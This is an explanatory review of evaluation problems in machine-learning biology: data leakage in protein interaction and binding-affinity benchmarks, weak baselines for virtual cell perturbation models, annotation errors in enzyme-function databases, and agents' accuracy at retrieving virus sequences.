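*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found data leakage in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. Their latest count, from May 2024, is 648 papers in 30 fields (Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*). One review found that 23 of 41 genomics papers had selected features using the training and test data together. Another found that 42 of 59 molecular biology papers had test data that were not independent of the training data.

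The total is probably far too low. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Narayanan and Kapoor note that when researchers look for leakage systematically, they often find it in most of the papers they sample. Medical fields dominate the list, perhaps because medical researchers check each other's work more. The evidence in a listed paper is weaker than it looked, though its conclusions may still be right.

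Kapoor and Narayanan divide leakage into three groups:

- **No clean separation between training and test data.** The 5,000-feature example belongs here, as do duplicated samples and studies with no test set at all.
- **Features that the model should not have.** A model that "predicts" diabetes from a list of medicines that includes insulin has been given the answer.
- **A test set that does not match the claim.** A test on familiar proteins, for example, says little about unfamiliar ones.

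### Samples that are related to each other

Suppose a study takes five blood samples from each of 40 people. A random split will put samples from the same person in both the training and test sets. A model can then do well by recognising the person, since many protein levels are fairly stable within an individual. Researchers can prevent this leakage by assigning each person, rather than each sample, to one of the two sets. The same applies to repeated measurements of a cell line. *Interfacing Machine Learning and Microbial Omics* (McElhinney, Catacutan and colleagues, 2022) warns about replicates and time series in studies of microbes, and adds that papers in the field seldom discuss leakage.

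Proteins with a recent common ancestor have similar sequences and often similar functions, so a model can predict the behaviour of one by copying what it learned about another. *Refnd* (2026) measured how this affects predictions of how well short proteins kill microbes. With a random split, a neural network's predictions had a correlation of 0.664 with the true values, against 0.599 for a simple linear model. Under one stricter split, the network's lead shrank from 0.065 to 0.022, and under another the linear model was slightly ahead. Leakage can therefore raise every model's score and also change which model appears to be best.

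The usual remedy is to group similar sequences, then assign whole groups to the training or test set. *SaltyMeta* (2026), which predicts whether short proteins taste salty, did this with a similarity threshold of 80% and made all its modelling choices on the training set. This threshold is fairly loose, because two sequences that are 79% similar can end up in different sets.

Training proteins that are related to test proteins do not always inflate the results. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) describes a protein model whose developers removed every training protein that was more than 30% similar to a test protein (131,440 of 423,885). The model's benchmark scores hardly changed.

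Leakage can also come from data added after a discovery. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model can predict a drug target discovered in 2022, using a knowledge graph downloaded in 2025. Deleting the link between the drug and its target is not enough, because the discovery will have led to other papers and database entries that point to the same answer. A fair test needs a copy of the graph from before 2022 and a model trained only on data from before then, since a language model's training text may already contain the answer.

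### Protein interactions: from over 90% to a coin toss

Many models use only the sequences of two proteins to predict whether they bind, and developers have often reported accuracies above 90%. Such high accuracies should have seemed suspicious because, as *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* points out, typical models use simple summaries, such as how often short combinations of amino acids occur, that don't show which parts of the proteins touch.

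In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retested six deep-learning models on seven datasets. They suspected that a model could take shortcuts, either by copying the interactions of similar proteins or by learning which proteins tend to interact regardless of the partner.

The second shortcut exists because the same protein appears in many pairs. In one human dataset, 87% of the interacting test pairs involved a protein that had almost always interacted in the training data, and 86% of the non-interacting pairs involved one that almost never had. A model that used only how often each protein had interacted in training, and guessed the remaining pairs, would be right about 93% of the time without comparing the two proteins.

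To test this, Bernett and colleagues randomized the interactions in the training data while keeping each protein's number of partners roughly the same. A model that relies on learning which proteins fit together should fail when trained on random partners. Accuracy fell only slightly in most cases and still reached 97% in the best one.

They then divided all the proteins into two groups with as little sequence similarity between them as possible. When they trained the models on pairs from one group and tested them on pairs from the other, every model performed at or near chance. The division had roughly halved the training data, which could have contributed. But models trained on a similar number of mixed pairs, with one protein from each group, still did very well when tested on pairs within a group. The lack of familiar proteins therefore explains the poor results much better than the smaller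 amount of data does.

Finally, the team built a larger dataset without these shortcuts, with equal numbers of interacting and non-interacting pairs. The best of the original models was right 56% of the time.

Later models have done better. *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction* (Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues, 2025) used the same dataset but described each protein with ESM-2, a language model trained on millions of protein sequences. This change alone raised one older model's score from 53% to 63%. ESM-2's training data may have included the test proteins' sequences, but the data had no labels for which pairs interact. Sequences therefore contain some usable information about interactions, though none of the designs the paper tested scored above 65%.

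An accuracy of 65% is still too low for choosing experiments from a long list. The best model found 58% of the interacting pairs and wrongly flagged about 28% of the pairs that don't interact. If one pair in 100 interacts, only about 2% of the model's positive predictions would be correct.

### Binding strength: near-duplicates in the benchmark

Drug designers want to know how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. Many models learn to predict this from PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein–molecule complexes with measured binding strengths, and developers test them on CASF2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* that 49% of the complexes in the CASF benchmarks had a near-duplicate in the training data. In each pair, the proteins had almost the same shape,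 similar molecules sat in similar positions, and the binding strengths were within a factor of ten.

The team removed these near-duplicates, along with training complexes that had nearly the same molecule as a test complex and a similar binding strength. Together these made up only 4% of the training data. They also thinned out clusters of similar complexes within the training set, which removed another 7.8%, and then retrained the models. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale, so an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

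| Method | Error with original training data | Error with cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Pafnucy (2018 neural network) | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS (the team's own model) | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS with no information about the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Average of the five complexes with the most similar molecules | 1.54 | 1.71 |

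Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to a factor of about 30. A third model, GenScore, lost much less accuracy and ended at 1.36. Graber and colleagues wanted to retrain more of the leading models but could not, mostly because the developers had not published the necessary code, instructions or data.

GEMS predicted binding strength fairly well from the original data even when the protein was left out of the input. Those predictions could not have been based on how the molecule and protein fit together, so they must have been based on which molecules tend to bind tightly.

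The effect also appears without retraining. The version of GEMS trained on the original data had an error of 1.22 on the whole benchmark but 1.48 on the 144 complexes that had no near-duplicate. The version trained on the cleaned data had a lower error of 1.37 on those 144, despite having less training data.

These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. The filter removed a lookalike only if its binding strength was also similar, so that models could still learn from small changes with large effects. The remaining close lookalikes are therefore the ones most likely to mislead a model, which makes the cleaned test harder than a typical new case. The same rule defined the 144 complexes. GEMS's result also needs some caution, because its developers substantially redesigned the model after it first did poorly on the cleaned data. If benchmark scores guide that kind of redesign, the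 benchmark gradually stops being new to the model.

A test set made of later discoveries avoids part of this problem. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) had already reorganised the database to reduce leakage and added a test set of complexes deposited since 2020. Newer work has started to use the cleaned versions. *GRIPHIN*, for example, reports results on the old benchmark and both reorganised datasets.

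### Choosing the split to match the claim

No split is right for every study. The choice depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Split | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model fills gaps among proteins already in the data | Random | A model can succeed by recognising familiar proteins |
| It works for new patients | By donor | Both sides may share a laboratory |
| It works in other hospitals | By laboratory | Needs data from several sites |
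| It works on unfamiliar proteins or molecules | By similarity | The result depends on the threshold |
| It predicts future discoveries | By date | New discoveries often involve well-studied families |

Researchers can combine methods of separating test data from training data. *PPI2Text* (2026), a model that describes protein interactions in words, has a test set of interactions first recorded after May 1, 2025. Its developers also screened for leakage from related proteins, which a cut-off date would not have caught.

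The amount of data lost to a strict split varies a lot. Removing near-duplicates took only 4% of the binding data, but proteins that appear in many pairs are much harder to separate. In *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation of machine learning protein–protein interaction prediction*, Nogueira-Rodríguez, Glez-Peña and colleagues (2025) worked with about 11,200 pairs of yeast proteins. To test on proteins absent from training, they had to delete every training pair that involved a test protein. They kept about as much training data as an ordinary three-fold split leaves, but only by shrinking each test fold to a fiftieth of the data, so testing about 220 pairs meant discarding roughly 3,500 others. A laboratory can train its final model on all the data, so a score from such a split may understate that model's performance.

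A split is too strict when it tests a situation that users will rarely face. *PPI2Text* includes a second test in which no test protein has a relative anywhere in the training data, and describes this as going beyond realistic applications. A biologist studying a human protein can usually find a relative that someone has already studied. But the strict test is the relevant one for claims about poorly studied proteins, where new hypotheses are often most valuable.

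Reporting results at several levels of difficulty is often better, because readers can then look up the score for proteins like the ones they study. *Enhancing Protein-Protein Interaction Prediction with Hierarchical Motif-based Multimodal Protein Embedding* (2026) gives separate scores for test pairs in which both, one or neither of the proteins appeared in training. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark* (2026) varies the permitted similarity between training and test proteins. As the limit rose from 25% to 33%, one model's score for locating binding sites went from 28.4% to 30.1%, a fairly small change.

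Even when a random split suits the claim, a single overall score can hide the shortcut that Bernett and colleagues found. Knowing that a protein interacts with many others does not help a biologist choose which of 50 candidates binds to it, so Bernett and colleagues seem too generous when they concede that existing models are already very accurate for familiar proteins. Nogueira-Rodríguez and colleagues address this problem by scoring the predictions for each protein separately. On a random split, these scores were about as low as the overall scores for proteins absent from training, and for those proteins they were lower still.

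## Comparing complex models with simple predictions

A model can pass a fair test on new data and still add nothing if a much simpler prediction does equally well. Biologists have debated this problem in "virtual cell" models, which predict how a cell's gene activity changes when someone switches off a gene or adds a drug. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form roughly 200 million gene pairs, too many for any laboratory to test. A good virtual cell would help researchers choose the few experiments worth running.

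Most of the training data come from an experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a gene down or up in a group of cells, then measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. They repeat this for hundreds or thousands of genes. Each intervention is called a perturbation, and a model has to predict the results of perturbations that were not in its training data.

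### The average and the sum

The simplest useful baseline is the average response over all the training perturbations. It is the same prediction for every new gene, so it carries no information about what that gene does. It can still score well because many perturbations disturb a cell in similar ways.

For a pair of genes, the usual baseline adds the two single-gene changes:

predicted activity = (activity with A perturbed) + (activity with B perturbed) − (activity in untreated cells)

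Activity is on a logarithmic scale, so this amounts to multiplying the two effects. Here is an invented example with three measured genes:

| | Untreated | A perturbed | B perturbed | Sum predicts | Measured with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Gene 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gene 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

A common measure of error is the L₂ distance, which is found by squaring the error for each gene, adding the squares and taking the root. The sum has an error of √(0.1² + 0.8² + 0²), or 0.81, compared with 2.66 for predicting no change. The sum's only large error is on gene 2, which fell by 2.2 instead of the expected 3. Biologists call such a departure from the sum a genetic interaction, and a complex model should be able to find these interactions.

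### Seven deep models lose to addition

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which learn from huge collections of cells before being adapted to a task, and the other two were GEARS and CPA. Two of the foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, were claimed to be able to predict the effects of perturbations. The other three, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE, were not designed for this, so the team added a simple layer that converted their output into gene activity.

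The first test used data from leukaemia cells in which an earlier study had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The team trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions on the other half. They repeated this with five random splits and measured error as the L₂ distance across the 1,000 most active genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the sum of the single-gene effects, which used no data on pairs.

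The sum of the two single-gene changes is a hard prediction to beat here because interactions are rare. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, about 4%. The models were also poor at finding these interactions. None did better than the "no change" prediction, which in effect flags an interaction wherever the two single-gene changes have a large sum. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were even more rarely correct.

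In a second test, on three other datasets, the models predicted the effects of single-gene perturbations that were not in their training data. No deep learning model was consistently more accurate than simply predicting the average response. The most accurate method was a linear model pretrained on measurements of the perturbations in a different cell line. Pretraining on perturbation experiments helped more than pretraining on ordinary cells, which helped only a little.

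The team asked the models' developers to check its code, so misuse of the models is a less likely explanation. But it capped fine-tuning at three days, and all four datasets came from cell lines, mostly cancerous, which may not represent normal tissue. Still, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, also found in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* that a simple baseline beat the best deep models.

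Complex models had looked better in earlier papers partly because they were compared with weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared GEARS with CPA, a "no change" prediction, and a model that spreads effects through a gene network on single-gene perturbations. CPA was not designed for unseen genes. scGPT's developers included a linear model, but according to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, that model seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation.

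### The case against the metrics

Defenders of deep learning reply that these tests use badly calibrated metrics. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) treats this objection as central to the dispute, and there are good reasons to take it seriously.

Hedging can lower a model's squared error, and predicting the average response is an extreme form of hedging. Suppose a perturbation raises either gene X or gene Y by 1, and a model can only guess which. If it picks one, its squared error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1 on average. Predicting 0.5 for both genes always gives 0.5. Predicting no change gives 1, the same average error as picking the right gene half the time.

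Correlating the predicted and measured changes from untreated cells, as researchers often do, has a different weakness. If most perturbations cause the same stress response, the average response will correlate well with all of them. *Systema*, an evaluation framework that aims to look beyond this shared response, found that simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets. This result supports the complaint about metrics, but it doesn't make the models look any better, because their good scores could also come from the shared response.

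A calibrated metric should clearly separate a useless prediction from an excellent one. Researchers can check this by scoring the average response as a floor and a repeat of the same experiment as a ceiling. If the two scores are close, noise will hide any skill a model has.

Deep models do outperform simple predictions on some metrics. One type of metric checks whether a prediction is closer to the measured response for the correct perturbation than to the responses for others. Predicting the average response can only score at chance, because the prediction is the same for every perturbation. *STRAND* (2026) reports that a linear baseline also scored at chance (5.0) on such a metric in every cell line, while the paper's own deep model scored 7.11 to 7.23. On the same gene pairs that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used, *PerturBench* (2024) found that several deep models beat a linear model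 on every metric, but the more elaborate ones were only about as good as a very simple neural network.

The hedging argument is convincing for comparisons with the average, but it explains much less well why the models lost to the sum, which makes a prediction specific to each pair. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also got the same overall result with a correlation that ignores the size of the predicted changes. Better metrics do not always favor deep models either. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a trivial linear baseline beat every tested deep variant on metrics meant to capture what is specific to each perturbation. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the matter as undecided.

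### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition meant to help settle such questions with new data. For 2025, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and withheld some of the results. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three metrics: the average error per gene, whether the model identified the right set of changed genes, and whether its predictions distinguished one perturbation from another.

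Teams soon found a weakness in the last of these, the discrimination score. It measures distance by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted change p and the measured change y for every gene. If a team inflates its predictions until each is larger than any measured change, the difference for one gene becomes

|p − y| = |p| − sign(p) × y

The first part is the same for every measured response. Only the sign of p then affects which response is closest to the prediction, so a team could improve its score by exaggerating its predictions. In *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics (2025) reports that transformed random data outscored the top models in some cases.

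This exaggeration increased a model's average error, but teams could ignore that because almost every model was already worse than the baseline on this metric, and the rules deducted no points for being even worse. Arc added a prize for consistency across seven metrics, which went to a deep generative model from Altos Labs. The main prize went to a hybrid that fed simple statistics, such as how often each gene changes, into a neural network. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression method from 1970 led for a while and finished 15th.

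In 2026 the Arc Institute made the task harder and ranked teams on six metrics. Participants saw only untreated cells from each test cell line and had to predict what turning down each gene would do (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). They could train on any other data, which helped a great deal because public experiments in two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes.

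The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) analysed the results of Arc's virtual cell competition, which came out in November. The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, and two independent researchers came second with 0.33. Illumina had a huge collection of its own perturbation data, while the runners-up had cleaned and combined 222 public datasets. The top five teams all started from measured responses in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell line. Even the third-placed team, which had a foundation model trained on 37 million cells, corrected the model's output with real experiments.

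According to DeepTech深科技, Arc's own analysis found two faults in the leading models. Their predictions for the same gene in different cell lines were too alike, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 compared with a measured 0.55. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical perturbation significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. A biologist using that list to choose follow-up experiments would mostly test genes that do not respond. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to what a measurement in another cell line shows.

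### Where the question stands in late 2026

Burke's remark suggests a stronger baseline than the average, which is to copy the response to the same perturbation from a cell line where someone has measured it. Many claims of success involve tasks where this is possible. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that its deep model outperformed CPA, GEARS and others. But ekernf01, in *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, points out that the model was trained on data from other cells for each perturbation, which makes the task easier than predicting the effect of a perturbation nobody has tried. Linear methods are strong competitors here too. One called COMPASS beat GEARS, scGPT and Arc's model State in unseen cell lines, according to *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026).

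The best recent evidence for deep learning comes from CellGemma, which Google DeepMind released on December 1. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*. The model learned from 564 million cell profiles and predicts only how a response differs from the average, so it gains nothing from repeating the average. Across 32 test settings covering drugs, genes, immune signals and patient data, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage recovered 31%.

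This is a real advance, and the blanket claim that deep models cannot beat the average is now out of date. It is less clear whether they beat the best simple method, because the main comparison leaves out the sum for gene pairs, the baseline that outperformed all seven models in 2025.

### One confirmed drug prediction

Benchmarks are only a means to finding hypotheses that hold up in the laboratory, and a virtual cell model has already produced such a hypothesis. In October 2025, Google and Yale University released C2S-Scale, a language model with 27 billion parameters that represents a cell as a list of gene names ordered by activity. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new Gemma model helped discover a new cancer treatment pathway* reports that the model simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two immune environments to find ones that make tumour cells more visible to the immune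 system. It predicted that silmitasertib would do this only under certain immune conditions, and experiments on human neuroendocrine cells confirmed the prediction.

The experiment supports a claim about one drug and one property of cells in a dish, but it is very little evidence of how often C2S-Scale is right. One success in one attempt is compatible with a success rate of anywhere from a few per cent to 100%. To estimate the rate, researchers could test 50 of the model's top-ranked drugs alongside 50 chosen at random and count the successes in each group.

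The model's broader record is poor. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, C2S-Scale did worse than the average response in 26 of the 32 settings. Its mean correlation with the measured changes was about 0.14, against 0.29 for the average response. These figures come from a team presenting a successor, but Google DeepMind helped build both models and had no obvious reason to make the older one look bad. The two results don't contradict each other, because a model can be right about one drug's effect on one property while predicting most of the cell's other changes badly.

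Wang and colleagues have now tested CellGemma's predictions in the laboratory. They used it to look for ways to increase GPNMB, a surface protein that engineered immune cells can target, on thyroid cancer cells. They screened nearly every human gene and 15,000 compounds by computer. Some of the compounds they then tested raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the tumour cells, but the effects varied between cell lines, and the Challenge entries had struggled to predict such variation.

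### Choosing a baseline and a metric in advance

The dispute has lasted partly because researchers can nearly always find a metric that favours their model. The best protection is to choose the baseline and metric before seeing any results, based on the decision the model will inform.

Suppose a laboratory can test only 20 of 500 candidate genes and wants those that raise a particular surface protein when turned down. A suitable metric is how many of the model's top 20 genes have this effect. Overall error across 19,000 genes would be a poor substitute, since a model could predict most genes well and still get this protein wrong.

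The baseline should be the best method the laboratory could use without the model. Here the average response cannot rank the 500 genes, because it gives them all the same value. Ranking the genes by their measured effects in the most similar cell line would be a much tougher comparison. For pairs of genes, the baseline should be the sum of their individual effects. For genes that nobody has perturbed in any cell, it should be a linear model trained on the available perturbations. If the test cells are a new type, the split between training and test data must also separate cell types.

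If the laboratory does need a score for the whole response, it must decide which genes to include. Slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL, 2025) describe the trade-offs. Noise can overwhelm the signal when the score covers all genes. The most active genes give clearer measurements but may not be the relevant ones. Scoring only the genes that changed most leaves out genes that stayed the same, so a model that predicts hundreds of false changes, as the Challenge winner did, would not be penalized for them.

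Quick checks on old data can reveal a bad metric before it does harm. Besides comparing the metric's floor and ceiling, the laboratory can multiply all the predictions by ten. If the score improves, the metric rewards exaggerated predictions.

The laboratory should also decide how large an improvement would matter. If 7 of the model's top 20 genes prove useful, compared with 6 of the top 20 chosen using measurements from another cell line, the difference could easily be luck, and the cheaper method is the sensible choice.

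## Checking the databases behind a prediction

Comparing a model with a baseline only works if the recorded answers are right. In protein research, those answers mostly come from public databases, where most of the listed functions are predictions. UniProt is the most widely used database of protein functions. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates, ranging from under 0.5% to 15%, of the share of UniProt proteins that have a link to experimental data. Software inferred most of the other functions by finding a similar protein and copying its entry.

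### How one mistake becomes many

Suppose a laboratory shows that protein A breaks down a particular sugar, and a curator records this in a database. Software then finds that protein B resembles A and assigns it the same function, although B really acts on a different sugar. Proteins C and D resemble B, so the software assigns them the wrong function too. A developer who downloads all four has one correct training label and three wrong ones. The trained model assigns the function to protein E, someone adds that prediction to the database, and the next model learns from five examples. The database then lists five proteins with the same function, but the only experimental evidence is for protein A.

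Held-out test data won't reveal the problem, because the test labels come from the same database. A model therefore scores higher if it repeats the mistake than if it gets B right.

Such mistakes are common among paralogs, genes that arose when an older gene was duplicated and the copies took on different functions. Paralogs can be very similar, and changing a few amino acids can change what an enzyme acts on. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite earlier findings that automatic methods can mislabel up to 80% of a family's members.

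Missing entries also cause problems. The database KEGG lists a function for the protein CT_611, but UniProt still lacked it in April 2024. A tool that relies on UniProt could present this known function as a discovery. Training also usually treats a missing label as a negative, so a model may learn that the protein does not have the function.

### An enzyme model and 453 of its predictions

Biologists classify enzymes with EC numbers, four-part codes in which the first part gives the broad type of reaction and the last usually specifies the substance the enzyme acts on. In *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) introduced DeepECtransformer, which predicts EC numbers from protein sequences. They randomly split 22 million enzyme sequences from UniProt into training, validation and test sets. On about two million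 test enzymes, 97% of the labels the model assigned were correct, and it found 95% of the true labels. Many of the test enzymes probably had close relatives in the training data.

The team then applied the model to 1,569 proteins from the bacterium *E. coli* whose functions lacked good experimental evidence, and it predicted EC numbers for 464 of them. To test the predictions, the team took the proteins that software predicted would dissolve well and randomly chose one from each of three enzyme classes. All three carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube. The developers' university, KAIST, announced that the model had been "used to discover 464 enzymes", but the paper states that predicted functions still need to be tested in experiments.

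One of the three proteins was YciO, which Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had studied more than a decade earlier. In *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, Thomas (2025) recounts that she knew the prediction for YciO was wrong and decided to check the others. Her team compared 453 predictions with databases and published experiments, one protein at a time.

| Verdict | Predictions |
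|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already gave the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than the existing entry | 27 |
| Correct, with evidence that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Impossible to confirm or refute | 42 |
| Implausible repetition of the same function | 126 |
| Contradicted by other evidence | 119 |

By this count 37% of the predictions were correct and 54% were wrong. (Thomas gives slightly different numbers, which come from an earlier version of the critique.)

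Of the 136 known functions, 121 had exactly the same EC number in UniProt, and 87% of those were already in the version that supplied the training data. The model may simply have reproduced them. Calling the matches "correct" is also somewhat generous, because the proteins had little experimental evidence and some of the matching entries may be predictions too.

One of the repeated labels was "histidine kinase", a type of enzyme that bacteria use to sense their surroundings. None of the 12 proteins with this label resembled the histidine kinase family, and experiments had already shown that eight have other functions, including one that helps to transport iron. The repetition alone does not prove an error, because *E. coli* has 29 annotated histidine kinases.

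Other predictions conflicted with the biology of *E. coli*. The model labelled the protein YjhQ as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce. It also assigned YrhB a function that another enzyme, QueD, already performs. Mutants without QueD lose this function, so YrhB evidently can't replace QueD. In 42 of the 119 contradicted predictions, the model confused one paralog with another.

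Of the three laboratory confirmations, the one for YgfF was a success, but the other two are weaker than they first appeared. For YjdM, the test-tube result conflicts with earlier evidence that *E. coli* lacks this activity, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues left the question open. YciO is a paralog of TsaC, an enzyme that helps to modify the RNA molecules used in building proteins. Kim and colleagues had found YciO more active than an enzyme from another bacterium, but de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues compared it with *E. coli*'s own TsaC and found it about 20,000 times slower. *E. coli* also cannot live without TsaC, even when it makes extra YciO. A protein can therefore carry out a reaction in a test tube without being responsible for it in the cell.

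Three successes in three tests would not have been strong evidence anyway. If only 37% of the predictions were right, tests of three randomly chosen predictions would all succeed about 5% of the time.

The critique also has limits, since it relied on existing evidence rather than new experiments on the rejected proteins, and implausible repetition is less certain evidence of an error than a direct contradiction. But the 119 contradicted predictions alone are 26% of the total, far more than the errors on the original test set would suggest.

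Most of the critics' checks need no laboratory. A researcher can look the protein up in several databases and use PaperBLAST, a tool that finds papers about similar proteins. They can then check whether the organism makes the substances involved and whether another gene already performs the predicted function. Counting how often the model gives the same label takes minutes and would have exposed the 12 histidine kinases.

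DeepECtransformer can also help find database errors. UniProt listed a protein from the alga *Botryococcus braunii* as a lactate dehydrogenase, but the model predicted malate dehydrogenase, and an experiment by Kim and colleagues confirmed the prediction. The model's predictions differed from the curated part of UniProt for 26,140 proteins. These entries are worth reviewing, but it would be a mistake to overwrite them automatically.

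### Functions that are not on the list

DeepECtransformer's neural network is a supervised classifier, meaning that it learns from examples with known labels. It has 2,802 possible outputs, one for each EC number with at least 100 sequences in the data. These make up about 35% of the 8,056 complete EC numbers that existed in July 2023. The network scores each output between 0 and 1 and reports those above a cut-off. If none scores high enough, the tool searches for similar proteins instead, which raises the number of EC numbers it covers to 5,360.

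A function that nobody has described has no EC number, so neither method can name it. The best possible output for a protein with such a function is no label, because any label would be wrong or at best incomplete. Adding more examples of known functions won't change this.

*Enzyme functional classification using artificial intelligence* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review from the same group, accepts that supervised training limits a model to the labels in its data, but does not discuss the critique of the *E. coli* predictions. It recommends contrastive learning, which places enzymes with the same function close together on a kind of map. A model called CLEAN uses this method and gives a new protein the function of its nearest neighbours. This helps with rare functions, but CLEAN can only assign existing EC numbers, and it assigns one even to proteins that are not enzymes.

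Examining how a model reached a prediction can reveal some errors. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues did this with LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input affects the output. Correct predictions depended strongly on a few positions in the protein, often ones known to matter for its function. Wrong predictions hardly depended on any particular position, which suggests that the model was defaulting to labels common in its training data.

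A prediction can be wrong even when the explanation for it looks sensible. Kim and colleagues examined which parts of YciO influenced the model most and found a pattern typical of TsaC's family. The pattern is real, because the two proteins have very similar active sites, but they have different functions.

### The pull towards well-studied genes

Models tend to do better on functions with many recorded examples. In Kim and colleagues' test, the rank correlation between the number of sequences for an EC number and the model's accuracy on it was 0.69. Accuracy was lowest for oxidoreductases, the class with the fewest sequences per EC number.

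Tools that rank genes using a knowledge graph or published papers have a similar bias toward well-studied genes. Suppose a graph has 10,000 points, 50 of which are linked to a disease, and a tool scores each gene by how many of those 50 it is linked to. Gene A is well studied and has 400 links, while gene B has four. If all the links were random, A would share 400 × 50 / 10,000 = 2 points with the disease on average, and B would share 0.02. A would therefore usually outrank B for this disease and for almost any other. Literature searches have the same problem, because a gene that appears in 10,000 papers will turn up alongside nearly every common disease.

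The simplest check is to compare the tool's ranking with a baseline that ranks genes by their total number of links, ignoring the disease. If the tool's top 100 includes 12 known disease genes and the baseline's includes 11, the tool has added very little. This baseline can be surprisingly strong, as it was for the protein interactions that Bernett and colleagues studied. Researchers can also ask the tool about an unrelated disease and see whether the same genes rank highest.

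A null model can test whether a gene's score is higher than expected by chance. Researchers rewire the graph at random many times, keeping each point's number of links the same, and recalculate the scores each time. For example, gene A might share three points with the disease and gene B only one. If about 32% of the random graphs give A at least three shared points, but only about 2% give B at least one, B is the more surprising candidate even though A has the higher raw score.

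This correction can go too far. If 5,000 little-studied genes have four links each, about 100 of them will share a point with the disease by chance, and a single wrong database entry could account for B's link. The source of that link is worth reading before anyone pays for an experiment. Some genes also have many links because they really are important in many diseases, so a famous gene may be the right answer.

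### Asking agents to fetch virus sequences

An AI agent can retrieve the wrong records even when the database is correct. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) tested this on NCBI Virus, a public portal for virus sequences. Researchers use the portal to track outbreaks and design diagnostic tests, and they usually select sequences by setting filters on its website. Software has no single way to apply all those filters, so an agent has to combine several data services and do some of the filtering itself.

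The team wrote 120 queries covering 40 pathogens, with a median of six filters each, such as host, location and collection date. It found the correct number of sequences for each query by running it by hand on the website. Six AI systems then attempted each query three times. The team also repeated the test with the systems told to use gget virus, a program it had built to reproduce the website's filters in fixed code.

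| System | Correct counts, unaided | Correct counts with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (using Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Some agents stopped partway through long downloads, which arrive in batches of up to 1,000 records. Others applied filters wrongly and returned too many sequences. Inconsistent records also caused errors. In one query about influenza in Korea, the three matching records had an empty location field and gave the region only as "Asia", but the name of the virus included "Korea".

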